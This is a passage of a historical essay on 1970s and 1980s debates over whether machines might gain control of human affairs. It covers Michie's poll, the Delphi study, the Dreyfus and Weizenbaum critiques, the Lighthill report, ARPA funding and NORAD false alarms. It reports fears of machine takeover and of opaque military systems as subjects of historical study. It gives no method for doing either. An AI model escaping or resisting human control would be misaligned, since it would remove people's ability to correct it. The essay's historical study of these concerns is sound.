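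Most respondents also expected the success of machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. Unless the two questions split the sample very neatly, some people must have expected both a richer culture and a substantial risk of losing control. Good had held a similar combination of views, thinking that the same machine might save the human race or make it redundant.

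### The Delphi study

Four Californian researchers presented a different kind of poll in August 1973 at the third international conference on AI, which drew more than 730 people to Stanford. Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler worked for the aerospace company Lockheed, and L. Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum worked at SRI. They asked about specific products rather than when a machine would equal a person. They divided AI into areas, imagined products that might come out of each, and put the list to a panel of specialists in a Delphi study, which questions experts in several rounds and shows them the group's answers in between. The panel estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale, and judged whether its uses and side effects were likely and desirable.

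This approach avoids the worst problem in Michie's poll, because it is much easier to agree on whether a shop sells a machine that takes spoken orders than on whether a machine has adult intelligence. But the rounds tend to pull opinions together. Experts who see they are in a minority may move towards the majority without having learned anything, so a narrow final range of dates may only reflect the panel's wish to agree.

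The most detailed list of the products is in Aird & Berlis' *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, a law firm's blog post that mixes the study's findings with jokes. According to the post, the products included medical diagnosis, voice recognition, self-driving cars, robot tutors, household robots, economic analysis, "computer psychiatry" and "computer adjudication". The last two would have machines do work that Weizenbaum and Gregory thought raised moral questions, and economic analysis comes close to the planning that *Life* expected computers to take over. The study also listed military use as a field for robotics.

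The post lists the products that the panel considered potentially dangerous. Automated inquiry systems raised the possibility of censorship, and automated monitoring threatened privacy. The list also includes mobile robots, computer psychiatry and robot tutors, but not computer adjudication. If the post is accurate, the panel worried more about machines teaching children than about machines deciding court cases. The blogger may have left something out, however, and the comments about "Big Brother" and "slaughterbots" are plainly his own. He reports that the study recommended careful planning for safety, privacy and ethics.

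The listed dangers are things that people might do to one another with better machines, much like the "democratic tyranny" in the Lake Como outline. None involves a machine that keeps power against its owners' wishes. This is partly because a panel that considers products one at a time will notice that a monitoring system invades privacy, but has no occasion to ask what happens when a country depends on all the products together, as Minsky and Michie had described.

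### Kling's reply

In October 1973 Coles printed a critical response to his own study in SIGART, the newsletter he edited. The response was by Rob Kling, an AI researcher who had just moved to the University of California at Irvine. Kling called the study the first comprehensive one of its kind and "a serious venture", but he thought its methods limited what anyone could conclude from it.

Kling objected that the panel had judged effects without knowing who would use the machines. The panel was bound to approve of one effect on its list, the "increased utility of data bases", because almost everyone prefers better information to worse. But if public bureaucracies were major users of large databases, he argued, they would gain power over individual citizens and over citizens' groups with little technical knowledge. Such shifts of power could be hard to reverse, he added, and judging them took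 training in sociology, politics and economics. Since the panel consisted of AI experts and engineers, Kling suggested adding a second panel of people with that training, though he recognised that the study had had little money.

He gave the example of a system the Mead company was developing to search legal precedents. In principle it could have helped any small-town lawyer who lived far from a law library, but it cost about $50,000 a year, so only the larger firms could afford it. A conference session on social implications had discussed the remote possibility of an automated courtroom judge, while existing legal technology was helping lawyers who already had ample resources.

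Kling's argument also bears on the forecast in *Life* that planners and generals would hand their decisions to computers. He pointed out that the FBI's national computer files did not record how arrested people's cases had ended, though the FBI could easily have added this. Organisations adopt the technology that suits their policies and neglect the rest. On this view, a government would delegate a decision to a machine only if somebody powerful gained by it, not just because the machine was convenient or fast. This is a good reason to doubt that delegation would happen automatically, but it is less reassuring about war, where the people in charge might gain a great deal from a faster system.

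His criticism of the Delphi panel applies even more strongly to Michie's question about takeover. It was reasonable to ask computer scientists about the progress of computers, but whether machines would come to control human affairs also depended on voters, officials and officers, and computer scientists knew no more about those people than anyone else did.

Kling also doubted that his colleagues wanted a real answer. He wrote that occasional attention to social effects "serves a ritual function" because it shows that scientists are responsible people, and that it was in their interest to label the effects of their work benign. The respondents to Michie's poll did roughly that when he asked them about human culture, but about half of those who replied declined to do so when he asked about takeover.

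## Critics of the predictions and the researchers' replies

Kling criticised how AI researchers studied the effects of their work, while Hubert Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum criticised the work itself and reached readers far outside the field. Dreyfus, a philosopher, argued that programmed computers would never understand the world as people do. If he was right, nobody needed to fear that such machines would outwit the human race. Weizenbaum put no limit on how intelligent computers might become, but he feared that people would let them make judgements that only people ought to make, and would come to rely on programs nobody understood.

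### Dreyfus on why the machines would not arrive

Dreyfus came to AI through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, a large American research organisation. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND engaged him to evaluate the AI work of Newell and Simon, and that he thought their programs solved certain kinds of problem without giving any insight into intelligence. In his report, Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, traced the field's confidence to a belief that intelligent activities differ only in how complex they are. On that view, a program that solves a simple puzzle is a first step towards one that can run a company. Dreyfus replied that programs leave out three things people do all the time:

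- *fringe consciousness*, a vague awareness of things outside the centre of attention, as when a chess player senses danger on one side of the board before working out any moves;
- *essence/accident discrimination*, or telling what matters in a situation from what does not;
- *ambiguity tolerance*, or coping with a remark that could mean several things without first listing the meanings.

Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and held that programmers could expect to succeed only in the two that did not require these abilities. Progress on the other two would need "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing model was the human brain. He was therefore ruling out only the programmed digital computer, the subject of Simon's forecasts, and not every possible thinking machine.

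Dreyfus extended the argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). According to Grabiner's summary in *Computers and the Nature of Man* (1986), he accused AI researchers of assuming that the mind takes in separate bits of information and processes them by formal rules. He drew on phenomenology, a school of philosophy that starts from how people experience the world. He argued that what people are doing and what they care about already make some things stand out, so they do not collect neutral facts and then calculate which ones matter. In his view, a programmer who tries to replace this with rules needs further rules for when each rule applies, and more rules for those.

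Dreyfus took his most quotable evidence from Simon's forecasts. He pointed out, "gleefully" in Grabiner's description, that no computer had become chess champion or proved an important new theorem in the ten years Simon had allowed. He concluded that computers had not done these things because they could not, and compared AI research to trying to reach the Moon by climbing trees. His conclusion is too strong, because an achievable goal can also take longer than forecast. The comparison with trees is better, because it explains how honest researchers could mislead themselves. Someone climbing a tree does get nearer the Moon, and can keep reporting progress until he reaches the top.

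AI researchers were furious at Dreyfus's criticism. Papert wrote a long rebuttal in 1968, and in the extract on The Daily Papert he accuses Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could work because he couldn't imagine how one might. Papert also mentions people who had told him not to bother defending Simon, since others "really have made false claims" about AI. So some of the people Papert talked to agreed that there had been exaggeration, whatever they thought of Dreyfus's philosophical arguments.

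Grabiner reports that other researchers likened Dreyfus to the seventeenth-century philosophers who had denied that a vacuum could exist. The comparison was a fair warning to him, but some impossibility arguments are correct, such as the one against perpetual motion, so his opponents still had to find the flaw in his. Dreyfus had said that people understand thinking too poorly to model it. Yorick Wilks, one of his opponents, replied that because people understand it so poorly, behavior is their only way to tell whether another person thinks, and Turing had proposed the same test for machines.

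Ordinary digital computers have since beaten the world chess champion and learned to translate and hold conversations. Many of the later programs learn from examples instead of following rules people wrote, so Dreyfus was more accurate about the methods of the 1960s than about the limits of digital computers.

Even in 1972, his argument offered little reassurance to anyone worried about delegating decisions to machines. A general can put a machine in charge of a warning system even if it can't tell the essential from the accidental, and he has more reason to worry if it can't.

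### Weizenbaum on therapists, judges and war

Weizenbaum's objection grew out of his 1966 program ELIZA, which could imitate a psychotherapist. Grabiner explains that the program followed simple rules. If a patient typed the word "mother", it responded with a request to hear more about the family. If nothing in the sentence matched its script, it went back to an earlier topic the patient had introduced with the word "my". Weizenbaum regarded this as clever pattern matching, but people believed the program could think, and some suggested that programs like it could provide therapy cheaply on a large scale. He was shocked because he took these reactions to mean that many people already saw human beings as complicated machines.

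After the 1972 article that Michie circulated at Lake Como, Weizenbaum set out his full case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes the book's best-known rule, that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", since nobody knows how to make them wise. Taken alone, the rule would no longer apply once somebody learned how.

McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, cites a passage of his book in which he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. He argued that a computer's intelligence must remain "alien" in some human affairs, however powerful it becomes, because it learns from a different kind of life. McCarthy cited people who are deaf, mute and blind, yet develop a view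 of the world much like everyone else's. Their example shows that understanding does not depend on having all the usual senses. But they still have human bodies and grow up among other people, and Weizenbaum thought a computer would lack that shared life.

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the clearest attempt to state the whole argument. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced nearly 300 pages to three steps:

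1. It is wrong to cause others to treat people as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot describe every part of human experience.
3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan doubted that the first step was as simple as Weizenbaum made it look, since people sometimes want to be treated as anonymous units, as in an election. He also warned that the argument, taken far enough, could make the worst human decision-maker seem better qualified than the best program. This is a real difficulty in court, where a defendant facing a prejudiced judge may gain little from the judge being human.

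Weizenbaum rejected the idea that someone could tell a computer everything a judge knows. Benjamin Kuipers, a young researcher at the MIT AI laboratory who later co-wrote the retrospective on Shakey, agreed with him about judges but for a different reason. After a seminar with Weizenbaum, Kuipers tried in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976) to restate the book's good points without its "harsh and sometimes shrill" accusations. He argued that judges and psychiatrists need to share a great deal of culture with the people before them, and that any intelligent computer would be separated from human beings by an enormous cultural gulf. He therefore considered a computer the wrong choice "as a technical judgment, rather than as a moral judgment". Better technology might narrow that gulf, but it would not remove Gregory's moral objection to machine judges.

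Weizenbaum's examples about war came largely from Vietnam. The American air force had secretly bombed Cambodia. In the version of the story in *Good Data Going Bad* (Tebbutt, 1984), a local computer replaced the Cambodian targets' coordinates with legitimate Vietnamese ones before sending battle details to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's computer then produced summaries that "proved" no such raids had taken place, and people believed them because they came from a computer. Officers chose the targets and somebody must have programmed the deception, so no machine took a decision away from anyone. But the example shows that people may stop questioning a report once a machine prints it, which would make delegation easier to slip into and harder to notice.

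A lecture slide in the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises another of Weizenbaum's examples, in which scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not feel that moral grounds were enough, so they proposed a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines. Darrach had forecast that generals would defer to machines, but Weizenbaum thought the deference began earlier, when people came to treat moral questions as engineering problems. People who think this way have little reason to object to a computer solving those problems.

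He also objected to what his colleagues were building. ARPA was funding research on speech-recognition programs, and he wrote that the project's sponsor saw it as "a long step toward a fully automated battlefield". He believed governments would also use such programs for snooping, citing an August 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency already used computers to sort intercepted cables and telex messages. He assumed that only technical limits had kept telephone calls out of the operation.

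### Programs nobody understands

Weizenbaum's ninth chapter, "Incomprehensible Programs", comes closest to the warnings of Wiener and Michie. According to Grabiner, it starts from the point that a programmer can make a program perform a task by trial and error, without thoroughly understanding how it does so. The program goes into use because it works. In Buchanan's summary, managers, doctors and other decision-makers then stop feeling responsible for the results because they cannot see the basis for them. The argument does not depend on the machine being intelligent or having aims of its own.

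McCarthy replied to Weizenbaum's attack on military "logicality" that if the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, one should criticise the assumptions and not logic itself. This is sensible advice when someone can find the assumptions, but possibly nobody can find them in a large program that many people have patched over the years.

Buchanan conceded the point about obscurity, calling it "a great shortcoming, but not one that has escaped notice". He proposed that programs should be able to show their reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about their assumptions. He added that a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override the program. He thought Wiener had raised the same concerns in a less inflammatory way, and he preferred Wiener's policy of giving people and computers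 the tasks that suit each.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg went further than Buchanan in accepting that programs would be hard to understand. In a review he had sent to *The New York Times*, Lederberg (1976) argued that some problems would need programs that grow more complex by themselves from a starting point that people provide. He agreed with Weizenbaum that their makers might be able to solve problems without understanding them. He therefore wrote that nobody should trust such a program merely because its designers were clever. It would be an experiment, "to be validated only by experience". Experience could validate a program that analyses chemical samples, since a chemist can check the results, but not one that manages a nuclear war, as Wiener had pointed out in 1960.

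Kuipers doubted that the problem would arise with truly intelligent machines. He thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that anyone could solve the hard problems of intelligence without a deep theory, so he expected the builders of such a machine to understand it. McCarthy's 1972 letter rests on the same assumption and has the same weakness. Kuipers also insisted that, until people know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, "a human is responsible for any act of a machine". A court could use this rule to assign blame, but it does not help the responsible person foresee what the program will do.

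Even some of Weizenbaum's critics shared his concern about this subject, although later writers have often treated him as what *The Lamp and the Lighthouse* (Loeb, 2021) calls "a lone Jeremiah". Students took up the subject too. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), an MIT master's thesis from January 1980, was devoted to it and was supported by an IBM research contract.

### The quarrel with McCarthy

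McCarthy (1976) was much angrier than the other reviewers. In a March 1976 draft, he wrote that Weizenbaum used computer science to support the view of three critics of technology, Lewis Mumford, Theodore Roszak and Jacques Ellul, that the scientific picture of the world is morally wrong. He also said that the book owed much to the New Left, the radical political movement of the 1960s. Weizenbaum replied in April that this was argument by "irrelevant political association". He said his main point was that no single way of seeing the world, whether science, religion or a political dogma, is enough to understand it.

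Two days later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) conceded that he would have to drop the sentence about the New Left unless he could put it more clearly, and admitted that he had been wrong to call science the main source of all knowledge. He still defended the Defense Department. Weizenbaum had assumed that his readers would consider American policy in Vietnam "murderous", but McCarthy thought that scientists' estrangement from defence had harmed the country.

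Much of the exchange concerned computer psychotherapy, on which the two were closer in practice than they sounded. Weizenbaum compared it to lobotomy, which "cures" some mental disorders but does terrible harm, and he feared that patients would come to see themselves as mere objects. McCarthy replied that an operation that destroys essential parts of a personality is not a cure. He did not support using any existing program for psychotherapy and thought that work on one was premature. But he objected to Weizenbaum calling the research "obscene". He believed that a movement to assess technology was trying to gain "power of approval over scientific work", and that once people called a colleague's research obscene, others would ask how to prevent it.

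McCarthy then challenged Weizenbaum to a public debate at MIT. He proposed asking whether science had become a "slow-acting poison", whether a computer could understand humans, and whether certain kinds of research, including ARPA's speech project, were immoral. He wanted to leave out whether the Defense Department was good or bad. He proposed no question about incomprehensible programs or about what an army should let a computer decide, the parts of Weizenbaum's book with the most immediate consequences.

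The exchange reached a wide professional audience. Kuipers, McCarthy and Weizenbaum filled ten pages of the June 1976 issue of the *SIGART Newsletter* (dblp, *SIGART Newsletter, Volume 58*). *Physics Today* printed McCarthy's review in January 1977. In *Book-review complaint*, the physicist Greenberger (1977) compared the choice of reviewer to "letting the wolf tend the sheep", since McCarthy was one of the people Weizenbaum had criticised.

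Buchanan invited Weizenbaum to respond in a Stanford memorandum that would contain all the reviews. Weizenbaum answered the most hostile review in detail but did not answer Buchanan's, which dealt most directly with opaque programs. In a September 1976 message, he said that he did not find Buchanan's review offensive and so did not "feel compelled by anger" to answer it. He thought it deep enough to deserve a carefully written reply, which he would not find time to write.

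### Whether some research should stop

Weizenbaum shared some concerns with the participants at Lake Como. They too worried about opaque systems, and Michie also worried about people's image of themselves. Kuipers shared this last concern and thought it would be bad to undercut "the ethical status of Man" by encouraging people to believe that they are only machines.

But the participants wanted to manage these dangers with audits, monitoring and better programs, while Weizenbaum wanted researchers to avoid some kinds of work. Buchanan reports that Weizenbaum opposed projects that "represent an attack on life itself", such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and projects that would substitute a machine for human respect, understanding and love. He also urged scientists to renounce work with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects".

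Buchanan objected that almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport would have side effects that nobody could foresee. He was right, but he overlooked the word "irreversible" in Weizenbaum's rule. Monitoring may be enough when people can undo the damage they discover, but Weizenbaum thought that society could not simply withdraw large computer systems it had come to depend on. Applying his rule still requires a judgement that nobody can make with confidence, since it is hard to know in advance that an unforeseen effect will be permanent.

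Buchanan objected more convincingly to how Weizenbaum defended these limits. When biologists proposed a pause in some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, Weizenbaum asked why they felt they had to give a reason. Buchanan replied that the public and its representatives cannot make informed decisions if scientists do not explain theirs. Weizenbaum said that he was not asking others to adopt his criteria, only to have the courage to refuse when an "inner voice" told them that something was wrong. Buchanan felt no safer knowing that a stranger had followed his conscience. Whole organisations decide whether to delegate, so one researcher's refusal to take part may have little effect.

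### The press and a television debate

By about 1980 the fear that machines would overtake people was familiar enough for essayists to treat it playfully. *The Mind in the Machine*, a *Time* essay from the early 1980s, began with a factory robot that had crushed a man to death in Japan, then moved on to Samuel Butler and science fiction. The writer found a paradox in these stories, in which robots will one day take over the world and yet a man can beat them every time. He suggested that people might keep a "perpetual edge" because creating artificial intelligence takes real intelligence. Arthur Samuel's checkers program shows that this does not follow, since it beat Samuel himself. The essay treated the fear as a literary theme and did not name anyone who should act on it.

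A February 1981 essay in *The Christian Science Monitor* was more technical. It said that most AI systems "do trivial things impressively", that early promises remained largely unfulfilled, and that the best chess programs, which by then played at master level, relied on brute-force search. Yet the writer saw no reason in principle why a machine could not eventually do better, and thought that people might create a superior branch of the evolutionary tree. He also remarked that the world already depended on computers in a way that "brooks no retreat", which he offered as a measure of their success before discussing whether they could think.

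Weizenbaum treated the same dependence as the main danger. In 1983, in The New York Review of Books, he reviewed *The Fifth Generation*, in which Feigenbaum and McCorduck urged the United States to match a Japanese programme to build intelligent computers. He quoted Simon and Newell's old claim about the "visible future" and called the ambition as absurd as it had been 25 years earlier. But he thought the outcome depended both on what computers could do and on whether people would surrender to the convenience of such machines and give up "their right and responsibility to determine their own values".

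He found support for his fears about war in the book. Feigenbaum and McCorduck attributed Israel's recent destruction of 79 Syrian aircraft largely to skilled human management of an electronic battle, and wrote that in future this "can and will be done by computer". They offered the delegation of military tasks to computers as a reason to fund research, though Darrach had presented it as a danger thirteen years earlier.

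In 1984 Weizenbaum debated Michie on a British television programme called *Voices*. David Tebbutt, a computer journalist, thought the programme was dreadful. He found Michie smug and too fond of interrupting, and thought Weizenbaum struggled for words and looked defeated. Even so, Tebbutt agreed more with Weizenbaum. In Tebbutt's summary, Weizenbaum argued that computer systems had already grown beyond human comprehension and that nobody could dismantle them without replacing them, so each would lead to a more advanced successor with effects nobody could foresee.

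Michie wanted future systems to be able to explain their reasoning, much as Buchanan had suggested in 1976. Tebbutt thought this would help, "assuming they are allowed time". Wiener had raised the same problem of time with fast machines. The producers had cast Michie as the defender of AI and Weizenbaum as its attacker, but the two men disagreed more about the remedy than about the danger. Michie himself had given a similar warning about computerised cities in 1973.

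Dreyfus and Weizenbaum addressed two of the three claims about machine control. Dreyfus took the claim that machines would outclass people seriously enough to spend years attacking it, and Weizenbaum built his case on people delegating control to machines. In Weizenbaum's account, people would be unable to take back control from systems that nobody can dismantle, but no machine tries to keep it. The third claim, that a machine pursuing its own aims could take over, worried Good and Fredkin but had almost no part in the dispute. McCarthy left it off his list of questions for the debate, although he had raised the possibility in his letter to Michie four years earlier.

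## What governments and armed forces did

Weizenbaum and McCarthy could disagree about machine control without anyone having to act, but governments had to decide which research to fund and which decisions to leave to computers. Their actions are therefore stronger evidence of what they believed. A government that expected machines to gain control would probably have regulated AI research, prepared for its effects or raced to be first, while one that didn't would have judged AI by its results and cost, like other research. Armed forces' actions are harder to interpret, because they may delegate decisions to computers for speed without holding any view about machine intelligence.

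### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Edinburgh was pressing for a PDP-10, the American computer that most US researchers used. The Council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who specialised in fluid dynamics, for an outsider's view. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and finished in July 1972. The Council published his survey with four replies in early 1973, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

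Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

- A, advanced automation, which aims to replace people in particular tasks, such as reading print or assembling products;
- C, computer-based research on the central nervous system, which uses programs to test theories in psychology and neurobiology;
- B, a "bridge" between the other two, which he called "building robots" and which included chess programs and robots that stack blocks.

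He thought that A and C had made respectable though disappointing progress, and that B had mostly failed. Without B, he saw no reason to treat AI as a single subject. He expected the useful parts to join the fields they served, such as control engineering and psychology, and he expected B to lose prestige and then funding.

His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has *n* options at each step and must look *r* steps ahead, it faces *n*<sup>*r*</sup> possible sequences. With 30 options, four steps give 810,000 sequences and eight give about 656 billion. A computer a thousand times faster could search only about two steps further. This is a serious objection to McCarthy's belief that better hardware alone would make a machine far more intelligent than humans, and it also casts doubt on Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion.

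Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that AI researchers had known about the problem for years. They used heuristics, rules of thumb that cut down the search, and nobody could yet know how much these would help. Lighthill answered that people had supplied the heuristics, so the intelligence in the program was human.

Lighthill reported that "able and respected scientists" had written to him that AI was another step in evolution, that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He did not name them, but his list of people whose work or comments he had used includes Good, who held similar views. The list also includes Minsky and McCarthy, but Michie complained that Lighthill had only read their publications and had never asked for their opinions.

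In response to the letters, Lighthill looked at how earlier predictions had turned out. He found that after 25 years the best chess programs played like county club players, and that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". He did not ask what would follow if his correspondents were right. He also refused to consider anything after the end of the century, which he thought too uncertain to affect research decisions. Most of the people who answered Michie's poll probably expected human-level AI later than that, so his review did not cover the machines they had in mind. This limit was reasonable for a council deciding on grants, but it meant that the review could not have identified any long-term danger.

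Neither Lighthill nor his four respondents discussed machines gaining control of human affairs. Lighthill came closest in an aside about programs for industrial and economic planning, work that Darrach's experts expected people to hand over to machines. He wrote, with an exclamation mark, that it would always be hard to establish that such a program "must necessarily have an acceptable output of plans and decisions", but he did not pursue the point.

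Elsewhere in the survey he described how officials dealt with a machine that people's lives already depended on. A British company had used conventional control engineering to build an automatic landing system for large aircraft. Before certifying it, the Air Registration Board demanded evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. This is a sensible way to delegate a decision, and it needs no theory of intelligence. But it works because engineers can test landings repeatedly and everybody agrees on what counts as a crash, whereas there is no agreed standard for the failure of an economic plan.

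Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical psychologist at Edinburgh, expressed the strongest worry in the volume. He feared that if advanced automation developed without regard to the study of the human mind, the results were likely to "inflict multiple injuries on human society", though he did not say what the injuries would be.

Michie's silence is more surprising, because he had organised the Lake Como meeting only a few months earlier and had asked 67 computer scientists about the risk of a takeover. In his reply to Lighthill, he compared robots to the wind tunnels that aircraft engineers use to test theories, listed the economic benefits of machine intelligence, and asked for a PDP-10. He cited his *Nature* article of February 1973, which contained the takeover result, but only for its review of theorems and programming methods. He evidently did not think that mentioning the danger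 would help his case with a funding council. If so, the Council had little chance to take the warning seriously, because the British researcher best placed to give it had left it out.

### The consequences in Britain and the televised debate

The published survey contained no costed recommendations, and Lighthill had removed his comments on particular British groups. Even so, according to an introduction to the online edition, it caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the Council, which lasted almost a decade. Powell writes that it was especially critical of Michie's research and had "cascading impacts" on his funding. She cites the historian Jon Agar, who argues that the episode forced Michie to consider how far his science should respond to practical problems. The next large British effort in AI grew out of a meeting in September 1982 and became part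 of the Alvey programme, a government scheme for computing research.

The BBC filmed a debate on the report at the Royal Institution in London in June 1973. AIAI's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017), a University of Edinburgh page with the recording, lists Lighthill's opponents as Michie, Gregory and McCarthy, who had all contributed to the Lake Como meeting. In its programme listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, the BBC recalled predictions that robots would "compete with - and even outstrip - human beings" by 2000, and asked whether these dreams were fading. The BBC therefore presented the prospect of machines outclassing people to its viewers as a dream rather than a threat.

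McCarthy's notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), mostly defend AI as a science. He wanted to argue that it studies intellectual mechanisms for their own sake, whether or not they have applications or resemble the brain. He compared chess in AI to the fruit fly in genetics, and planned to ask whether Lighthill would do genetics on elephants. He also conceded that too many researchers were satisfied once a computer had done something new, and learned little from it.

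*Outline of Debate Presentation* touches on control in one line, where McCarthy suggested that people should perhaps go on deciding which problems deserve a solution, at least "for the time being". The remark looks like an answer to Lighthill, who had written that problem solving is no good without the feelings that tell people which problems are the right ones. As in his 1972 letter to Michie, McCarthy was content to let people supply the goals and machines the solutions. His qualification suggests he did not regard the arrangement as permanent, but he did not explain it further.

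### What Congress and ARPA required

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) confirms that most federal support for American AI came from ARPA and other parts of the Defense Department. Several British researchers, by contrast, had told Lighthill that they wanted to keep their work civilian. If Minsky's warnings had alarmed anyone in Washington, the conditions attached to American defense funding should have reflected it.

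Congress imposed the best-known condition through the Mansfield Amendment, part of the law that authorised military spending for the fiscal year 1970. It barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The amendment covered all defence research, so it does not show what Congress thought about AI. *Department of Defense R&D in the University* found that it hardly changed the department's work at Stanford, where most contracts already met the test. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* argues that it did lasting harm at ARPA by moving the agency from basic research towards applications, and that the harm continued even after Congress softened and then repealed the wording.

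George Heilmeier, who became ARPA's director in January 1975, went further in this direction. Researchers now had to include milestones in their proposals. Les Earnest of the Stanford AI laboratory objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries". According to Telepolis, the agency's computing office returned to military command and control and spent a smaller share of its budget on universities. By then ARPA had spent more than $35 million on AI over ten years, and some defence officials doubted that the military had gained much from it. In August 1975 McCarthy learned that headquarters would not fund so much work on formal reasoning, because understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on "tangible Defense problems". Newell later described Heilmeier's attempts to cut back speech recognition research, which Weizenbaum had feared would lead to an automated battlefield.

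A customer who thinks the product may not work would ask these questions. A milestone also rewards a laboratory for getting a machine running sooner, whether or not anyone understands it, so the new rules did not encourage researchers to study the dangers Minsky had described.

Minsky may have warned the Pentagon as he claimed, even if no one wrote it down. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, historians of ARPA's later AI programme quoted by the Good Science Project, write that in the 1960s and 1970s programme managers often sought proposals by contacting researchers directly, so he could have warned officials repeatedly in conversation. Those officials may also have lacked the authority to act on his warnings.

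*There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the AI community as a whole grew steadily throughout the 1970s despite the pressure for results. American officials therefore kept funding AI and asked for something they could use, but they neither restrained it nor rushed to build a superior intelligence before the Soviet Union.

### Computers in air defence and nuclear warning

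The armed forces were meanwhile giving computers a larger part in decisions about war, without needing artificial intelligence. The American air defence system SAGE, which entered service in 1958, combined reports from many radars into a single picture. Its computers calculated an interceptor's course and could send steering instructions to the aircraft. Officers at the consoles identified the intruders and assigned the weapons. The military wanted the system because bombers had become too fast for people to plot by hand. *Life* later gave a similar reason for surrendering strategy to machines.

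Missiles left even less time to respond, since one could reach the United States from the Soviet Union in about half an hour. By the 1970s, satellites and radars sent reports of possible launches to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. Its computers in Colorado sorted the reports and passed warnings to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Only the president could order a nuclear attack, but he and his officers would have had to rely on information from the computers.

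On 9 November 1979, screens at these command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Interceptors took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, found that no sensor had detected a launch, and called off the alert within minutes. Test data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system.

On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The officers were suspicious because the number of missiles kept changing in ways that made no sense, the displays at different command posts did not match, and the sensors had again detected nothing. The same fault recurred three days later. Engineers traced it to a failed chip, worth less than a dollar, in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. That equipment constantly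 transmitted test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

Samuel had assured Wiener in 1960 that, apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine puts out only what people have put in. Human input caused the 1979 alarm, and a malfunction caused those of 1980. The alarms had little to do with what the programmers intended or with any will in the machine.

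People caught the errors because they had a second source of information and a few minutes to check it. A program could have made the same comparison if its designers had anticipated the faults, but they had anticipated neither. The alarms are therefore good evidence for keeping a person in the decision, provided that person has time to question what the screen shows. They are weaker evidence that a person will always question it, since three successes are a small sample.

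### Strategic Computing

In October 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) announced Strategic Computing, a programme to build intelligent machines for the armed forces. The agency planned to spend about $600 million on it in the first five years. The army would get a self-driving vehicle, the air force an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and the navy a system to help commanders manage a battle at sea. Japan's plan for a new generation of intelligent computers helped DARPA justify the cost.

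Most of these machines were to advise people or relieve them of dangerous work. But the plan also covered defence against nuclear missiles, where the Defense Department's research agency expected that the need to react quickly would probably force the military to rely almost completely on automated systems. *Life* had suggested thirteen years earlier, for the same reason, that the department might have to leave such decisions to machines. The agency did not predict that the machines would keep control, and it described automation as a requirement rather than a danger.

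Critics soon opposed the idea in two articles in the American magazine *The Nation*, which Kreitner (2025) recalls in *A Warning From the Past About the Dangers of AI*. In 1983 Stan Norris, a researcher at the Center for Defense Information, described CIA work on computers that would form hypotheses from intelligence, and projects to replace soldiers with robots. He thought such weapons made war by miscalculation more likely. In February 1985 Paul Edwards, then a graduate student and later a historian of computing, accused DARPA of putting a key part of the nuclear trigger "in the ghostly hands of a machine".

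Edwards thought people were seduced by the idea of an intelligence more logical and reliable than their own, especially one that might protect them from nuclear war. But he argued that because people write the programs and can never anticipate every situation, computers "will always be untrustworthy nuclear guardians". He wanted governments to disarm and build peaceful contacts instead. The false alarms support his premise, since both kinds of fault surprised the designers. His "always" is harder to defend, because officers also meet situations nobody prepared them for. The relevant comparison is between a computer and a frightened person with ten minutes to decide. Disarmament would remove the problem, but it gave the two sides no guidance on how to run their warning systems until then.

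Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of discussions at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, made a similar case from inside the industry. Its members argued that nobody could test a battle system under realistic conditions, and that the promise of AI would give leaders false confidence in it. Weizenbaum had objected to such work since 1976. These critics feared that the government would trust inferior machines, a concern that did not depend on believing in the superhuman ones Good and Fredkin had feared.

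DARPA went ahead, and spent roughly $1 billion over the following decade. The programme produced useful technology but nothing close to general intelligence.

### Human control in the 2020s

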